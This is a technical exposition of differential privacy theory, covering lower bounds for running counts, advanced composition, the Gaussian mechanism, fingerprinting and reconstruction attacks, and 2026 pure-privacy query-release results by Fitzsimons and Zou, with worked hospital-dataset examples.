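3. The observer divides the stream into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on, for about log₄(n/k) levels. At each level, they compare the first quarter with the third and the second with the fourth, using the midpoint between the largest and smallest remaining values in each quarter. If J is in the second quarter, for instance, the first and third lie on either side of the step, so their midpoints differ by k. The comparisons give each quarter a score, and the observer adds up the scores along the path to each block. Without interference from the mechanism's errors, the path to J gains half a point per level.
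4. Now suppose the mechanism had run on the flipped stream instead. Its output would contain no information about J, and the score along the path to J would behave like a random walk around zero. The chance of a high score would be exponentially small in the number of levels. The two streams differ in k bits, so by group privacy the chance of a high score on the original stream is at most e^(kε) times as large. Because k is a small multiple of log(n)/ε, it is still small.
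5. The mechanism's own errors must therefore hide the step at a constant fraction of the levels. To do so, the midpoints of its errors in different quarters must differ by more than k.

Each such difference widens the range of the errors. If the midpoints of two quarters are k apart, the range over the whole interval exceeds the average range of its four quarters by at least k/2. The range therefore shrinks by an average of order k at each level of the tree where the errors hide the step, as we move down towards a random block. Since a range cannot be negative, the range over the whole stream must be at least of order k·log(n), which is log²(n)/ε.

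This theorem describes how fast the error grows but gives no useful figure for a real stream. The proof applies only when nε exceeds e^5500, a number with more than 2,300 digits, and its constants are tiny.

Bairaktari and colleagues use a binary tree to write the mechanism's error at each time step as a sum of contributions from the tree nodes above it. They show that the unpredictable parts of these contributions accumulate towards the root. To prove that those parts are large, they hide a change of size D at an unknown position, and a decoder searches for it from the top of the tree, using noisy counts as hints. The decoder follows each hint with probability 3/4, because the noise at different nodes may be correlated and some hints will be wrong. Compared with a coin flip, a correct hint multiplies the chance of staying on the right path by 3/2 and a wrong one halves it, so the search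 can tolerate a few wrong hints.

If the unpredictable noise is small compared with D, this decoder beats random guessing by a factor exponential in the height of the tree. The packing argument shows that this is possible only if D is at least of order log(n)/ε. The unpredictable noise must therefore be of this order at a large share of the nodes, and adding it up over log n levels gives log²(n)/ε.

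Harrison and Leeman developed their proof interactively with ChatGPT 6 Astra and several Gemini models, starting from an earlier paper by Bairaktari and Larsen. Upadhyay (2026), in *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting*, explains the first version of the proof, credits it to Astra, and proves steps that the preprint only stated. According to Upadhyay, the main new idea was to choose the position of the hidden change at random. The 2010 bound had already used blocks of repeated bits, and later work by other researchers had used random streams. Bairaktari and colleagues obtained their result without AI and used Astra only to help write it up.

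### Running counts under approximate privacy

The earlier paper by Bairaktari and Larsen settled the case of approximate privacy with a fixed epsilon and a small fixed delta. The necessary error there is of order (log n)^(3/2), and the binary tree achieves it with Gaussian noise. The error is smaller because the noise at each node can be of order √(log n) instead of log n.

This reduction in error disappears when delta is small enough to offer real protection. Harrison and Leeman show that, for a fixed epsilon, the necessary error grows as (log n)^(3/2) · √(log(1/δ)) while delta shrinks towards 1/n. Once delta is 1/n or smaller, the rate is log²(n), as under pure privacy, and the tree with Laplace noise is optimal up to a constant factor.

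## Does a weaker definition of privacy lower the price?

Under pure differential privacy, the error on k separate counts grows in proportion to k. Allowing a small delta lets it grow as √k instead.

Laplace noise of scale k/ε makes k counts ε-differentially private, and no better analysis can prove a smaller epsilon for the same noise. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) explains why. Suppose one patient's record raises all k counts by 1. A published list in which every number lies above the true count is then exactly e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. Such a list appears only if all k noise terms are positive, which has probability 2^(−k), or about 10^(−30) for a hundred counts. Under pure differential privacy, the curator must still add enough noise to cover this event, but a definition that includes delta lets the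 curator ignore it.

### Advanced composition

The privacy loss of an output t is the logarithm of the ratio that differential privacy limits:

L(t) = ln( Pr[M(x) = t] / Pr[M(x′) = t] ).

Pure privacy requires L to lie between −ε and ε for every output. For (ε, δ)-privacy, it is enough that L exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The losses of independent releases add up. Basic composition bounds their sum by assuming that each takes its largest value, while the advanced composition theorem uses the fact that the losses mostly cancel.

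1. Suppose each of k releases is ε₀-differentially private. Each loss then lies between −ε₀ and ε₀.
2. The average loss is much smaller, at most ε₀²/2. In randomised response with ε₀ = 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.1 with probability 52.5% and −0.1 with probability 47.5%, which averages 0.005.
3. The total loss therefore averages at most kε₀²/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, it exceeds this average by more than ε₀·√(2k·ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ.

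Together the k releases are (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε = kε₀²/2 + ε₀·√(2k·ln(1/δ)).

A hundred releases at ε₀ = 0.1 add up to ε = 10 under basic composition and to about 5.8 under advanced composition with δ = 10^(−6). The gap widens when the same basic total is split into more, smaller losses. Ten thousand releases at ε₀ = 0.001 also add up to 10 under basic composition, but to only 0.53 under advanced composition. Vadhan notes that nearly the same proof works when the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

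### The Gaussian mechanism

The Gaussian mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each count. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function, and subtracting two shifted copies of it leaves a straight line. The privacy loss is therefore itself Gaussian. If one record can change each of d counts by 1, the loss has mean ρ and variance 2ρ, where

ρ = d/(2σ²).

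The loss exceeds ρ + 2·√(ρ·ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ, so the curator sets this expression equal to ε and solves for σ, which comes out slightly above √(2d·ln(1/δ))/ε.

With d = 1,000 yes/no attributes, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^(−6), the Laplace mechanism needs noise of scale 2,000, which has a standard deviation of about 2,830 people. The Gaussian mechanism needs a standard deviation of about 335. That figure relies on a slightly loose tail bound, and computing δ exactly lowers it to about 255. Most of the gain comes from the privacy accounting, since advanced composition would also let the curator use Laplace noise of scale 335, with a standard deviation of 474.

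| Number of counts, d | Laplace, standard deviation | Gaussian, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 28 | 34 |
| 100 | 283 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 2,828 | 335 |
| 10,000 | 28,284 | 1,061 |

The table uses the simple formula at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^(−6). For up to 14 counts, the Laplace mechanism is more accurate and gives the stronger guarantee. It keeps this advantage for a histogram with any number of bins, because one record changes at most two of them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing*, use histograms to argue that the poor accuracy of pure privacy is "oftentimes a myth". Allowing a nonzero δ helps when one record can change many answers at once.

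A delta of 10^(−6) allows a mechanism to publish everything one time in a million, but the Gaussian mechanism does not do this. With σ = 335 and 1,000 counts, the privacy loss exceeds 0.5 less than once in a million runs, and it exceeds 1 with probability below 10^(−25).

### Where the packing proof breaks

Under pure privacy, the packing theorem shows that the error on d attributes must be at least of order d/ε. Its proof compares datasets that differ in about d·ln(2)/ε records, which is 1,385 when d = 1,000 and ε = 0.5. If the definition also allows a delta, group privacy guarantees nothing for datasets that differ in more than about ln(1/δ)/ε records, which is 28 at the same ε when δ = 10^(−6). Group privacy therefore doesn't require the outputs on two datasets 1,385 records apart to overlap.

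The packing bound is false under the weaker definition, because the Gaussian mechanism's error can fall below it. With 10,000 attributes and ε = 0.5, every pure mechanism has some dataset on which its largest error is at least 6,930 people more than half the time. The Gaussian mechanism's largest error averages about 4,300. With 1,000 attributes, the packing bound is only 692 people, below the Gaussian mechanism's average of 1,150, so it doesn't prove that pure mechanisms must do worse. The best pure mechanism described so far, which chooses the noise for all counts jointly, has a largest error of about 2,000 in that case.

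Allowing a small delta barely changes the lower bound for a single count. The two-dataset proof at ε = 0.1 changed only 21 records, well within the limit of about 138 for that epsilon. A delta of 10^(−6) shifts the probabilities compared in the proof by less than 0.001 percentage points, so the bound of 10.5 people still holds. Vadhan proves more generally that the error on one count is of order 1/ε with or without a small delta, provided the dataset is large enough.

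### Finding participants in published averages

Lower bounds for many counts under approximate privacy need another method, and it starts from an attack. Code each attribute as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and suppose a hospital publishes the averages q₁, …, q_d over its n patients. An attacker knows a target's record y and the average θ_j of each attribute in the wider population, and computes the score

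T = Σ q_j · (y_j − θ_j), summed over the d attributes.

If the target isn't in the dataset, y has no influence on q, so the score has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most √d. If the target is in the dataset, their record pulls each average slightly towards y_j, and each term has a positive expected value of (1 − θ_j²)/n. This is tiny for one attribute, but over d attributes it adds up to order d/n, which stands out from the random variation once d is well above n².

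Suppose a study of 100 patients publishes exact averages for 100,000 genetic variants, with population averages spread evenly between −1 and 1. Participants score about 667 on average and outsiders 0, with a standard deviation of about 118 in both groups. An attacker who assumes that anyone scoring above 333 participated is wrong about 0.2% of the time. According to *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* (2023), the attacker doesn't need the exact population averages, only a close approximation from enough reference samples. Attacks of this type on exact statistics led the US National Institutes of Health to take summary statistics of some genomic datasets offline, as Vadhan recounts. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the study has the same disease.

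Publishing something other than the exact averages doesn't help if it is still accurate. The fingerprinting lemma proves this by adding up the scores of all participants, a quantity that *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (2025) also uses for its lower bounds. Consider one attribute, with θ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and let g(θ) be the average value that the mechanism publishes when the population average is θ. The mechanism can respond to θ only through the records x₁, …, x_n. Differentiating their probabilities with respect to θ gives

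E[ q · Σ (x_i − θ) ] = (1 − θ²) · g′(θ).

Averaging over θ and integrating by parts turns the right-hand side into ∫ θ·g(θ) dθ from −1 to 1. This equals 2/3 if g(θ) = θ, and is at least 2/3 − α if g(θ) is always within α of θ. Over d attributes, the average participant's score is therefore at least (2/3 − α)·d/n for any mechanism this accurate.

Differential privacy also puts an upper limit on the same score. The average score is zero when a fresh record replaces the target's, so privacy keeps the average to at most about ε·√d when the target's record is included, as long as δ is far below 1/n. The lower and upper limits can both hold only if n is at least of order √d/ε.

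Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2015), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, first proved a bound of this kind. They showed that privately estimating d proportions to within 1/3 takes √d records, up to logarithmic factors, while about log d random records are enough without privacy. Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, a tool against film piracy. A distributor marks the scenes of each customer's copy with a pattern of zeros and ones, chosen so that if several customers splice their copies together, the result can still be traced to at least one of them. The proof treats the patients' records as the marked copies and the private mechanism as the pirate. If the mechanism's averages are accurate, rounding them gives a spliced copy, and the tracing algorithm identifies a patient whose data was used.

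Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, found the exact dependence on delta. To answer d attribute averages with an average error of α, as a fraction of the dataset, a mechanism needs

n ≥ c · √(d·ln(1/δ)) / (αε)

records for some constant c. In people, the error is of order √(d·ln(1/δ))/ε, so the Gaussian mechanism is optimal up to a constant factor. The theorem covers any delta from slightly below 1/n down to exponentially small in n. As delta approaches e^(−d), the bound rises to d/ε and the saving over pure privacy disappears, much as it does for running counts once delta reaches 1/n.

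The logarithm comes from copying records. Copying each of n/k records k times leaves the averages unchanged, so a mechanism for n records also works for n/k people, with the weaker guarantee that group privacy gives to k records. The argument sets k near ln(1/δ)/ε, the largest group size that still has any protection. The tracing attack then has far fewer people to tell apart, so it succeeds with fewer attributes. The factor 1/(αε) comes from a reduction by Steinke and Ullman, which turns a mechanism with parameter ε and error α on n records into one with parameter 1 and a fixed error on about αεn records. Any lower bound at ε = 1 therefore grows by a factor of 1/(αε).

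According to *Better and Simpler Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation* (2023), fingerprinting has become the usual method for proving lower bounds under approximate privacy, while packing remains more common for pure privacy. Lyu and Talwar have extended fingerprinting to very large sets of questions, and *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) uses it to show how much memory some private algorithms need.

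### Reconstruction, whatever the definition

A curator who gives up differential privacy must still lose some accuracy to protect the data, because accurate answers to enough questions reveal almost the whole dataset. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003, three years before differential privacy was defined. Vadhan gives two versions of their attack.

Each of n patients has one secret bit, such as a diagnosis, and the attacker asks how many patients in a chosen subset have the value 1. In the first version, the attacker asks about every possible subset, and each answer is wrong by at most E people. The attacker then picks any assignment of bits that agrees with every answer to within E, and at least one exists because the true dataset qualifies. One of the subsets contains exactly the patients whose true bit is 1. For that subset, the true count and the count under the attacker's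 assignment are both within E of the published answer, so they differ by at most 2E, and the attacker has wrongly assigned 0 to at most 2E patients. By the same argument, the attacker has wrongly assigned 1 to at most 2E of the patients whose true bit is 0, so at most 4E bits are wrong in total. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 25 people, the attacker gets at least 900 diagnoses right.

This takes 2^1000 questions. The second version needs only about n, each about a random subset that includes each patient with probability 1/2, but the errors must be below a small constant times √n. If an assignment is wrong for more than a tenth of the patients, its count on a random subset usually differs from the true count by order √n, because the differences add up like a random walk. One question fails to rule out such an assignment with some small probability p, so n independent questions all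 fail with probability p^n. There are at most 3^n patterns of differences, so if p is well below 1/3, the questions almost certainly rule out all such assignments.

Trying every assignment would take exponential time, but a linear program finds a good one efficiently. Dwork, McSherry and Kunal Talwar showed that an efficient attack still works even when about 23% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong.

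The attack applies under any definition of privacy that forbids a release from exposing nine diagnoses in ten, so a weaker definition can do little to improve accuracy on such questions. If a curator adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each patient's bit and sums the noisy bits, the typical error on a random subset is √n/ε. This method satisfies pure differential privacy, and its error is only a factor of about 1/ε above the level at which reconstruction becomes possible.

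However, the attack implies no minimum error for a single count. A rule that forbade only reconstruction would let the hospital publish an exact count of its diabetics.

### Could another definition be cheaper?

Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, ask whether any reasonable definition that handles repeated releases well could differ substantially from differential privacy. They consider any rule that assigns each algorithm a number for its privacy loss, and require four properties:

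1. Reordering the records, or replacing every value according to a fixed rule before running the algorithm, does not increase the loss.
2. No algorithm counts as private if its output lets someone recover 90% of the records when the data come from a sufficiently varied population.
3. Running ℓ algorithms on the same data multiplies the loss by at most about ℓ^c, for some c below 1.
4. With k times as many records, some version of the algorithm solves the same task with about 1/k of the loss.

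The paper proves that any algorithm private under such a rule has an (ε, δ)-differentially private counterpart that solves the same statistical tasks. The number of records the counterpart needs is at most a polynomial in n, 1/ε and ln(1/δ).

The central step resembles reconstruction. Suppose an algorithm's output distribution usually changes noticeably when a new sample replaces the old one. If the algorithm is run about n times, with the possible values randomly relabelled before each run, each run helps distinguish the true dataset from the alternatives, and together the runs reveal almost all of it. The second property rules this out, so by the third property a single run must have a substantial loss. Algorithms with a small enough loss must therefore have stable outputs, and earlier work had shown how to make a stable algorithm differentially private.

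Blanc and colleagues also show that all four properties are needed. Without the rule about reordering, an algorithm that publishes the first half of the dataset could count as perfectly private. Without the rule about replacing values, a definition could allow an algorithm to publish the entire dataset whenever one value appears in at least 60% of the records. If losses may add up linearly, publishing half the records can again count as private.

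The theorem still allows a weaker definition of privacy to need far fewer records. In the informal version, converting an algorithm that uses n records into a differentially private one increases the number to about n², and the bound in the formal version is a higher power of n. An alternative definition could therefore work with 1,000 records where differential privacy needs a million or more. The theorem also cannot rule out a reduction like the one from k to √k that separates pure from approximate privacy, because that reduction is polynomial. It covers only tasks about a population from which the records are a random sample, and the conversion may take an impractical amount of computation. It does not cover pure differential privacy, whose losses add up linearly.

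### Turning approximate privacy into pure privacy

If delta were only a technical nuisance, a curator could run an approximate mechanism and remove delta afterwards. Lin and colleagues do this with a procedure they call purification. It takes the output of an (ε, δ)-private mechanism, a list of d numbers in a bounded set, and treats it in two steps:

1. With a small probability ω, replace the output with a uniformly random point of the set.
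2. Add Laplace noise to each number, with a scale proportional to δ^(1/d)/ε′.

The result satisfies pure privacy with parameter ε + ε′. On neighbouring datasets, the distributions of the original outputs satisfy the pure inequality except for a stray probability of order δ, which could lie anywhere in the set. The random points from the first step spread a little probability everywhere, so a ball of radius r holds an amount proportional to r^d. If that amount exceeds δ, moving outputs by a distance of about r is enough to absorb the stray probability. Laplace noise can hide a move of that size just as it hides one person's effect on a count.

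The exponent 1/d makes the added noise large when d is large. With d = 1,000 and δ = 10^(−6), δ^(1/d) is about 0.986, so the noise would be almost as wide as the whole set of possible answers. To reduce δ^(1/d) to 1%, the original mechanism needs δ = 10^(−2000). In general, keeping the noise small requires ln(1/δ) to be of order d, which turns the approximate rate √(d·ln(1/δ))/ε back into the pure rate d/ε.

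For the 1,000 attributes at ε = 0.5, Gaussian noise with such a small delta has a standard deviation of about 6,070 people before purification adds anything, more than twice that of plain Laplace noise.

Purification is more useful where good approximate algorithms exist but good pure ones are slow or unknown. When an analyst fits a model with d parameters by minimising a convex loss, the purified algorithm has an excess loss of order d/(nε), ignoring logarithms, the best possible under pure privacy. Lin and colleagues estimate that it takes about n²·ε^(3/2) + d steps. The earlier pure method with the same accuracy needs at least d⁴n³. Purification does less well on large sets of counting queries. Fitzsimons (2026), in *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate*, points out that its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of records, while approximate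 privacy allows the square root.

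## How accurately can a very large set of questions be answered?

Suppose a hospital network has a million patients and records 20 yes/no attributes for each. It wants to publish a million counts, such as how many women over sixty smoke and have diabetes. At ε = 1, adding separate Laplace noise to each count requires a noise scale of a million people, which is the size of the whole patient population, so the published counts would be useless.

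But the million answers all come from one dataset, and there are only 2^20 (about 1.05 million) possible records. Every count can be computed from a histogram of how many patients have each possible record. If the network adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to each entry of this histogram before publishing it, the error in a count that covers half of the possible records has a standard deviation of 2,048 people. The largest of a million such errors is about 10,000 people on average, or 1% of the dataset.

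The histogram's error grows as √|X|, so its answers become too inaccurate to use when records have more attributes. At 40 attributes, the error has a standard deviation of 2.1 million people, which is more than the number of patients. Better methods replace √|X| with a power of log|X|, and log|X| grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. From here on, "error" means the largest error among all k answers, as a fraction of the dataset's size.

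### The small-database method

Blum, Ligett and Roth (2013), in *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy*, the journal version of a 2008 paper, start from the fact that a small random sample answers a huge number of questions fairly well. Draw m records at random from the dataset. By the Chernoff bound, the sample's answer to one query is off by more than α with probability at most 2e^(−2mα²). The probability that any of k queries is off by more than α is at most k times as large, which is below 1 once

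m > ln(2k) / (2α²).

So some database of this size answers all k queries to within α. For a million queries and α = 5%, about 2,900 records are enough, no matter how many patients there are.

Publishing the sample itself would expose the patients in it. The curator instead considers every possible database of m records, including those that look nothing like the real one, and picks one with probability proportional to

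exp(−εn · error / 2),

where "error" is that database's largest error on the k queries. This is an instance of the exponential mechanism, a general method for privately choosing a good option from a list. One patient's record changes each error by at most 1/n, so the choice is ε-differentially private, by the same argument as for the inverse sensitivity mechanism.

The list contains |X|^m databases, and most of them are bad. One whose error exceeds the best by t has a weight smaller by a factor of e^(−εnt/2). Even all |X|^m databases together are unlikely to win once t exceeds 2m·ln|X|/(εn). Substituting the value of m gives a total error of about

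α + ln(2k) · ln|X| / (α²εn).

A larger sample lowers the first term but lengthens the list and raises the second. The two are equal when α³ = ln(2k)·ln|X|/(εn), so the error is of order

(log|X| · log k / (εn))^(1/3).

The number of questions now affects the error only through its logarithm. Going from a million questions to a trillion raises the error by about a quarter.

For the hospital network, this expression is 5.8%. With the constants in the calculation above, the best database size is about 1,330 records, and the total error is about 11%. But the number of databases the curator would have to score has 8,000 digits.

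### Multiplicative weights, round by round

Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum found a much faster approach in 2010, called private multiplicative weights. In 2012, Hardt, Ligett and McSherry, in *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release*, turned it into an algorithm named MWEM. It maintains a synthetic dataset, which is a guess at how many people have each possible record. The guess starts with the n people spread evenly over all |X| values and improves over T rounds:

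1. Select: the exponential mechanism, with privacy parameter ε/(2T), picks a query on which the synthetic and real datasets disagree strongly.
2. Measure: the curator adds Laplace noise of scale 2T/ε to the real answer to that query, which gives a number a.
3. Update: for every possible record that satisfies the query, the curator multiplies the synthetic count by exp((a − s)/(2n)), where s is the synthetic answer. The curator then rescales all counts so that they add up to n again.

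The output is the average of the synthetic datasets from all rounds. The two private steps in each of the T rounds together use ε/T of the privacy budget, so the total is ε. Updating is post-processing, so it uses none of the budget.

Suppose the hospital with 1,000 patients, 130 of them diabetic, records only diabetes and smoking. The synthetic dataset starts with 250 people in each of the four groups, so it has 500 diabetics. In the first round, suppose the curator selects the diabetes query and measures 141. The curator then multiplies the sizes of both diabetic groups by exp(−359/2000) ≈ 0.84 and rescales, which reduces the number of synthetic diabetics from 500 to 455. The update also changes the answer to every other query that overlaps with diabetes, so a limited number of measurements can improve a million answers.

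The number of useful rounds is limited. Relative entropy measures how far the synthetic dataset is from the real one:

Σ b(x) · ln(b(x)/a(x)), summed over all possible records x,

where b(x) and a(x) are the shares of people with record x in the real and the synthetic dataset. It is at most ln|X| at the start, when a(x) is uniform, and it can never be negative. Apart from the effect of noise, an update on a query with error α lowers it by an amount proportional to α². So an error of α or more can persist for only about log|X|/α² rounds, and after T rounds the error is down to about √(log|X|/T).

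More rounds also mean more noise, because each one gets a smaller share of the budget. Selecting among k queries with a budget of order ε/T misses the worst one by about T·log k/ε people. The total error is therefore about

√(log|X|/T) + T · log k / (εn).

The two terms are equal when T^(3/2) = εn·√(log|X|)/log k. Substituting this T into either term gives (log|X|·log k/(εn))^(1/3), the same cube root as for the small-database method. For the hospital network, the terms are equal at about 4,200 rounds.

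Hardt and colleagues prove a bound with explicit constants, 2 for the learning term and 10 for the noise term. With these constants, the best number of rounds is about 900 and the guaranteed error is 37%. Real data is often much easier than the worst case. For range queries on census and blood-donation data, ten rounds gave smaller squared errors than any of the earlier matrix mechanisms could achieve, especially at small epsilon. When epsilon was large or the queries were simple, measuring every query directly worked better.

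### The conjectured square root

The noise term grows in proportion to T because pure privacy requires basic composition. With approximate privacy, advanced composition lets each round use about ε/√T, so the noise term grows only as √T. Balancing the terms again gives an error of order

(log|X| · log(1/δ))^(1/4) · √(log k / (εn)).

A curator needs four times as many records to halve this error, but eight times as many if the error shrinks at the cube-root rate. For more than a decade, nobody knew whether the slower rate was unavoidable under pure privacy.

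Nikolov and Ullman (2021), in *Optimal Query Release for Pure Differential Privacy*, conjectured that it did not, and that the best error under pure privacy is of order

√(log|X| · log k / (εn)).

For the hospital network, this is 1.4% instead of 5.8%. They also conjectured a rate of √(log|X|/(εn)) for the root-mean-square error over the k queries, which does not depend on k. *Private Query Release via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (Nikolov, 2022) proved this second conjecture using a random projection, which compresses a long list of answers into a shorter one while nearly preserving distances. The conjecture about the largest error remained open until 2026.

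Both 2026 solutions use a version of multiplicative weights that skips the measurements. In each round, the algorithm selects a query and a direction, such as "the synthetic number of diabetics is too high", and moves the synthetic dataset by a fixed step. Anyone who has the list of selections, called the transcript, can replay the updates. The curator therefore only needs to make the transcript differentially private.

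A parameter λ controls how strongly the selection favours large errors. A question and direction in which the synthetic answer is wrong by u people is selected with probability proportional to e^(λu). On average, the selected error is within ln(2k)/λ people of the largest one. Basic composition requires λ to be of order ε/T, while the square-root rate requires λ to be about ε/√T.

With the larger λ, the privacy losses of different rounds largely cancel in most transcripts. But pure privacy must also hold for the few very unlikely transcripts in which almost every selection points towards the same person's record.

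### The distance-penalised envelope

In July 2026, Fitzsimons proved the conjecture by changing the probabilities of the transcripts directly. Let p_y(ω) be the probability of transcript ω on dataset y, and let d(x, y) be the number of records in which x and y differ. The envelope for the real dataset x is

E_x(ω) = max over all datasets y of e^(−(ε/2)·d(x, y)) · p_y(ω).

The mechanism publishes transcript ω with probability E_x(ω)/Z_x, where E_x is the envelope and Z_x is its sum over all transcripts. If a transcript is very unlikely on x but likely on a neighbouring dataset, the envelope raises its probability on x to a level comparable to that on the neighbour.

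Replacing one record of x changes every distance d(x, y) by at most 1, so the privacy proof for the inverse sensitivity mechanism also applies here. If every dataset had only one possible transcript, the two mechanisms would be the same.

Proving that the mechanism stays accurate is harder, because the envelope also raises the probability of transcripts that lead to bad answers. Each distant dataset contributes little, but there are exponentially many of them. Fitzsimons handles this by sampling, much as in the small-database method. A few randomly chosen record changes can stand in for all R changes between two datasets, and the number of such combinations doesn't depend on n. For suitable parameters, each transcript's largest probability among datasets within distance R, summed over all transcripts, is at most e^(εR/6). The penalty of e^(−εR/2) shrinks faster than this bound grows, so Z_x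 never exceeds 1 + 2e ≈ 6.4.

The resulting expected error is at most

129e · min{1, √(ln(2|X|) · ln(2k) / (εn))}.

Fitzsimons verified the privacy and accuracy proofs in the proof checker Lean. The constant 129e is about 351, so the bound for the hospital network is 5.1, which is uninformative because a proportion can never be wrong by more than 1. At this size, the mechanism in the proof publishes 0 for every query. It starts using the data at about 7.2 million records, and the bound falls below 1 at about 26 million.

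Running the mechanism at that size would also be computationally infeasible. It would have to choose among all sequences of more than 1,400 selections from two million signed queries, and computing the envelope of one sequence requires maximizing over all |X|^n datasets.

### Smoothing the input

Soon after Fitzsimons's proof, *Pure Differentially Private Query Release via Laplace Input Smoothing* (Zou, 2026) achieved the same rate in polynomial time. Zou's mechanism leaves the selection process unchanged but occasionally alters its input. For each possible record, with a tiny probability π, the curator adds Laplace noise of scale 8/ε to the number of patients with that record. The selection process then runs on the resulting histogram.

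If π is 0.1/(32·|X|), the whole histogram stays exact in at least 99.7% of runs. The randomness of the selections provides most of the privacy, and the rare noise protects against the unlikely transcripts. The proof is based on how the logarithm of a single transcript's probability changes as the number of patients with a given record varies continuously.

1. The slope of this curve measures the privacy loss. Each round can add up to 2λ to it, so it can reach 2λT, which is the obstacle from basic composition.
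2. The curve cannot bend downwards quickly. In each round, its second derivative is −λ² times the variance of a random quantity between −1 and 1, so over all rounds it is at least −Tλ². Write r = λ√T, so that this bound is −r².
3. A steep slope s therefore takes a distance of at least s/r² to flatten out. Over that distance, the logarithm of the probability rises by at least s²/(2r²). A transcript with a large privacy loss must be far more likely on some nearby histogram.
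4. Adding noise to the input averages the transcript's probability over nearby histograms. The logarithm of a Laplace-averaged probability has a slope of at most κ = ε/8. If the original slope s is above κ, the average exceeds the original probability by a factor of at least (1/4)·exp((s − κ)²/(2r²)).
5. At s = κ + r·√(2·ln(4/π)), this factor is 1/π. For steeper slopes, the averaged part therefore outweighs the original even though it has a weight of only π, and it flattens the combined curve. The slope of the mixture never exceeds κ + r·√(2·ln(4/π)).

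Zou chooses λ so that both parts of this bound are at most ε/8. Replacing a patient's record changes two bins by one person each, so the total privacy loss is at most ε/2, which is within the budget. λ can then be of order ε/√(T·log|X|) instead of ε/T. With about εn/log k rounds, the learning and selection errors both reach the conjectured square root.

According to Zou, the idea of using the second derivative first came up in conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro about a different problem, and GPT-6 Astra helped with the derivation. The running time is of order |X|·k·T, or about 7 × 10^16 steps for the hospital network. This count treats each exact operation on real numbers as one step, so the theorem does not directly cover an implementation with rounding errors.

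The table compares the methods for the hospital network, with n = 10^6, ε = 1, |X| = 2^20 and k = 10^6.

| Method | Error before constants | Error with known constants | Feasible for small \|X\|? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy histogram | 0.4% | about 1% | yes |
| Small database | 5.8% | 11% | no |
| MWEM | 5.8% | 37% | yes |
| Envelope (Fitzsimons) | 1.4% | no useful bound | no |
| Input smoothing (Zou) | 1.4% | 65% | yes |

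The 65% error bound follows from Zou's constant of 24√3 with a failure probability of 10%. It is worse than publishing 1/2 for every proportion, which is never off by more than 50%. However, Zou's bound shrinks faster as the dataset grows and falls below MWEM's at about 28 million records, where both are about 12%. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, so either algorithm may do much better in practice.

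The noisy histogram is more accurate in this example because the number of possible records is about the same as the number of patients. With 40 attributes, the histogram is useless, while the square-root rate rises only from 1.4% to 2.0%.

### Matching lower bounds

No purely private mechanism can improve on the square-root rate for every large set of queries. Hardt proved this in a 2011 doctoral thesis with a version of the packing argument. As Fitzsimons recounts, the theorem applies for a fixed epsilon and a large enough n, when k exceeds n^(1+c) for some constant c > 0. Some set of k queries then forces an error of order

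√(log k · log(|X|/n) / (εn)).

If |X| also exceeds n by a factor of at least a fixed positive power of n, then log(|X|/n) is of the same order as log|X|, and the bound matches what the new mechanisms achieve. The hospital network meets neither condition. Its |X| is barely larger than n, so log(|X|/n) is close to zero, and the bound does not rule out the histogram doing better.

Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, proved a lower bound for approximate privacy. For some set of k queries, an error of at most α requires

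n ≥ c · √(log|X| · log(1/δ)) · log k / (εα²)

records for some constant c. Multiplicative weights achieves this rate under approximate privacy, so the bound is tight up to a constant.

The construction divides the records into about log k/α² groups and gives each record a string of about log|X| attributes. The queries combine groups and attributes in so many ways that accurate answers to all of them reveal the attribute averages within most groups. The fingerprinting bound for attribute averages then requires each group to have about √(log|X|·log(1/δ))/ε records. Multiplying by the number of groups gives the theorem's bound.

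The theorem holds for ε below 1 and for δ between 1/|X| and 1/(log|X|·log k). A purely private mechanism also satisfies approximate privacy for any δ, so setting δ = 2/|X| gives a lower bound for pure privacy of order log|X|·log k/(εα²) records, which again matches the square-root rate.

The theorem also requires α to be above 2^(−(log|X|)^(1/9)). With 20 attributes, it therefore doesn't apply to errors below about 40%, and it applies to an error of 1% only when records have tens of millions of attributes. Like the lower bound for running counts, it establishes a rate of growth but gives no usable figure for a real dataset.

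Random queries can be much easier to answer accurately than worst-case queries. For k random queries under approximate privacy, Lyu and Talwar show that about 1/α² records are enough for a root-mean-square error of α, ignoring the privacy parameters, as long as α is well above √(log|X|/k). This number doesn't depend on k or |X|. When α is below that threshold, the number of records needed jumps to about √k/α.

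### What approximate privacy still saves

Pure privacy now has the same square-root dependence on n as approximate privacy, but it can still need more records. Dividing the two rates for n shows that it needs about

√(log|X| / log(1/δ))

times as many, ignoring constants. With 1,000 attributes and δ = 10^(−9), this is a factor of 5.8. With 20 attributes, log|X| is smaller than log(1/δ), so approximate privacy offers no advantage in the rate. Since δ has to be far below 1/n, the saving appears only when the number of possible records is much larger than the number of people.

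### Polynomial time in what?

MWEM and Zou's mechanism run in time polynomial in |X| because they update a weight for every possible record. But |X| doubles with each binary attribute, so twenty attributes require about a million weights and a hundred require about 10^30. An efficient mechanism for such records would have to run in time polynomial in the number of attributes.

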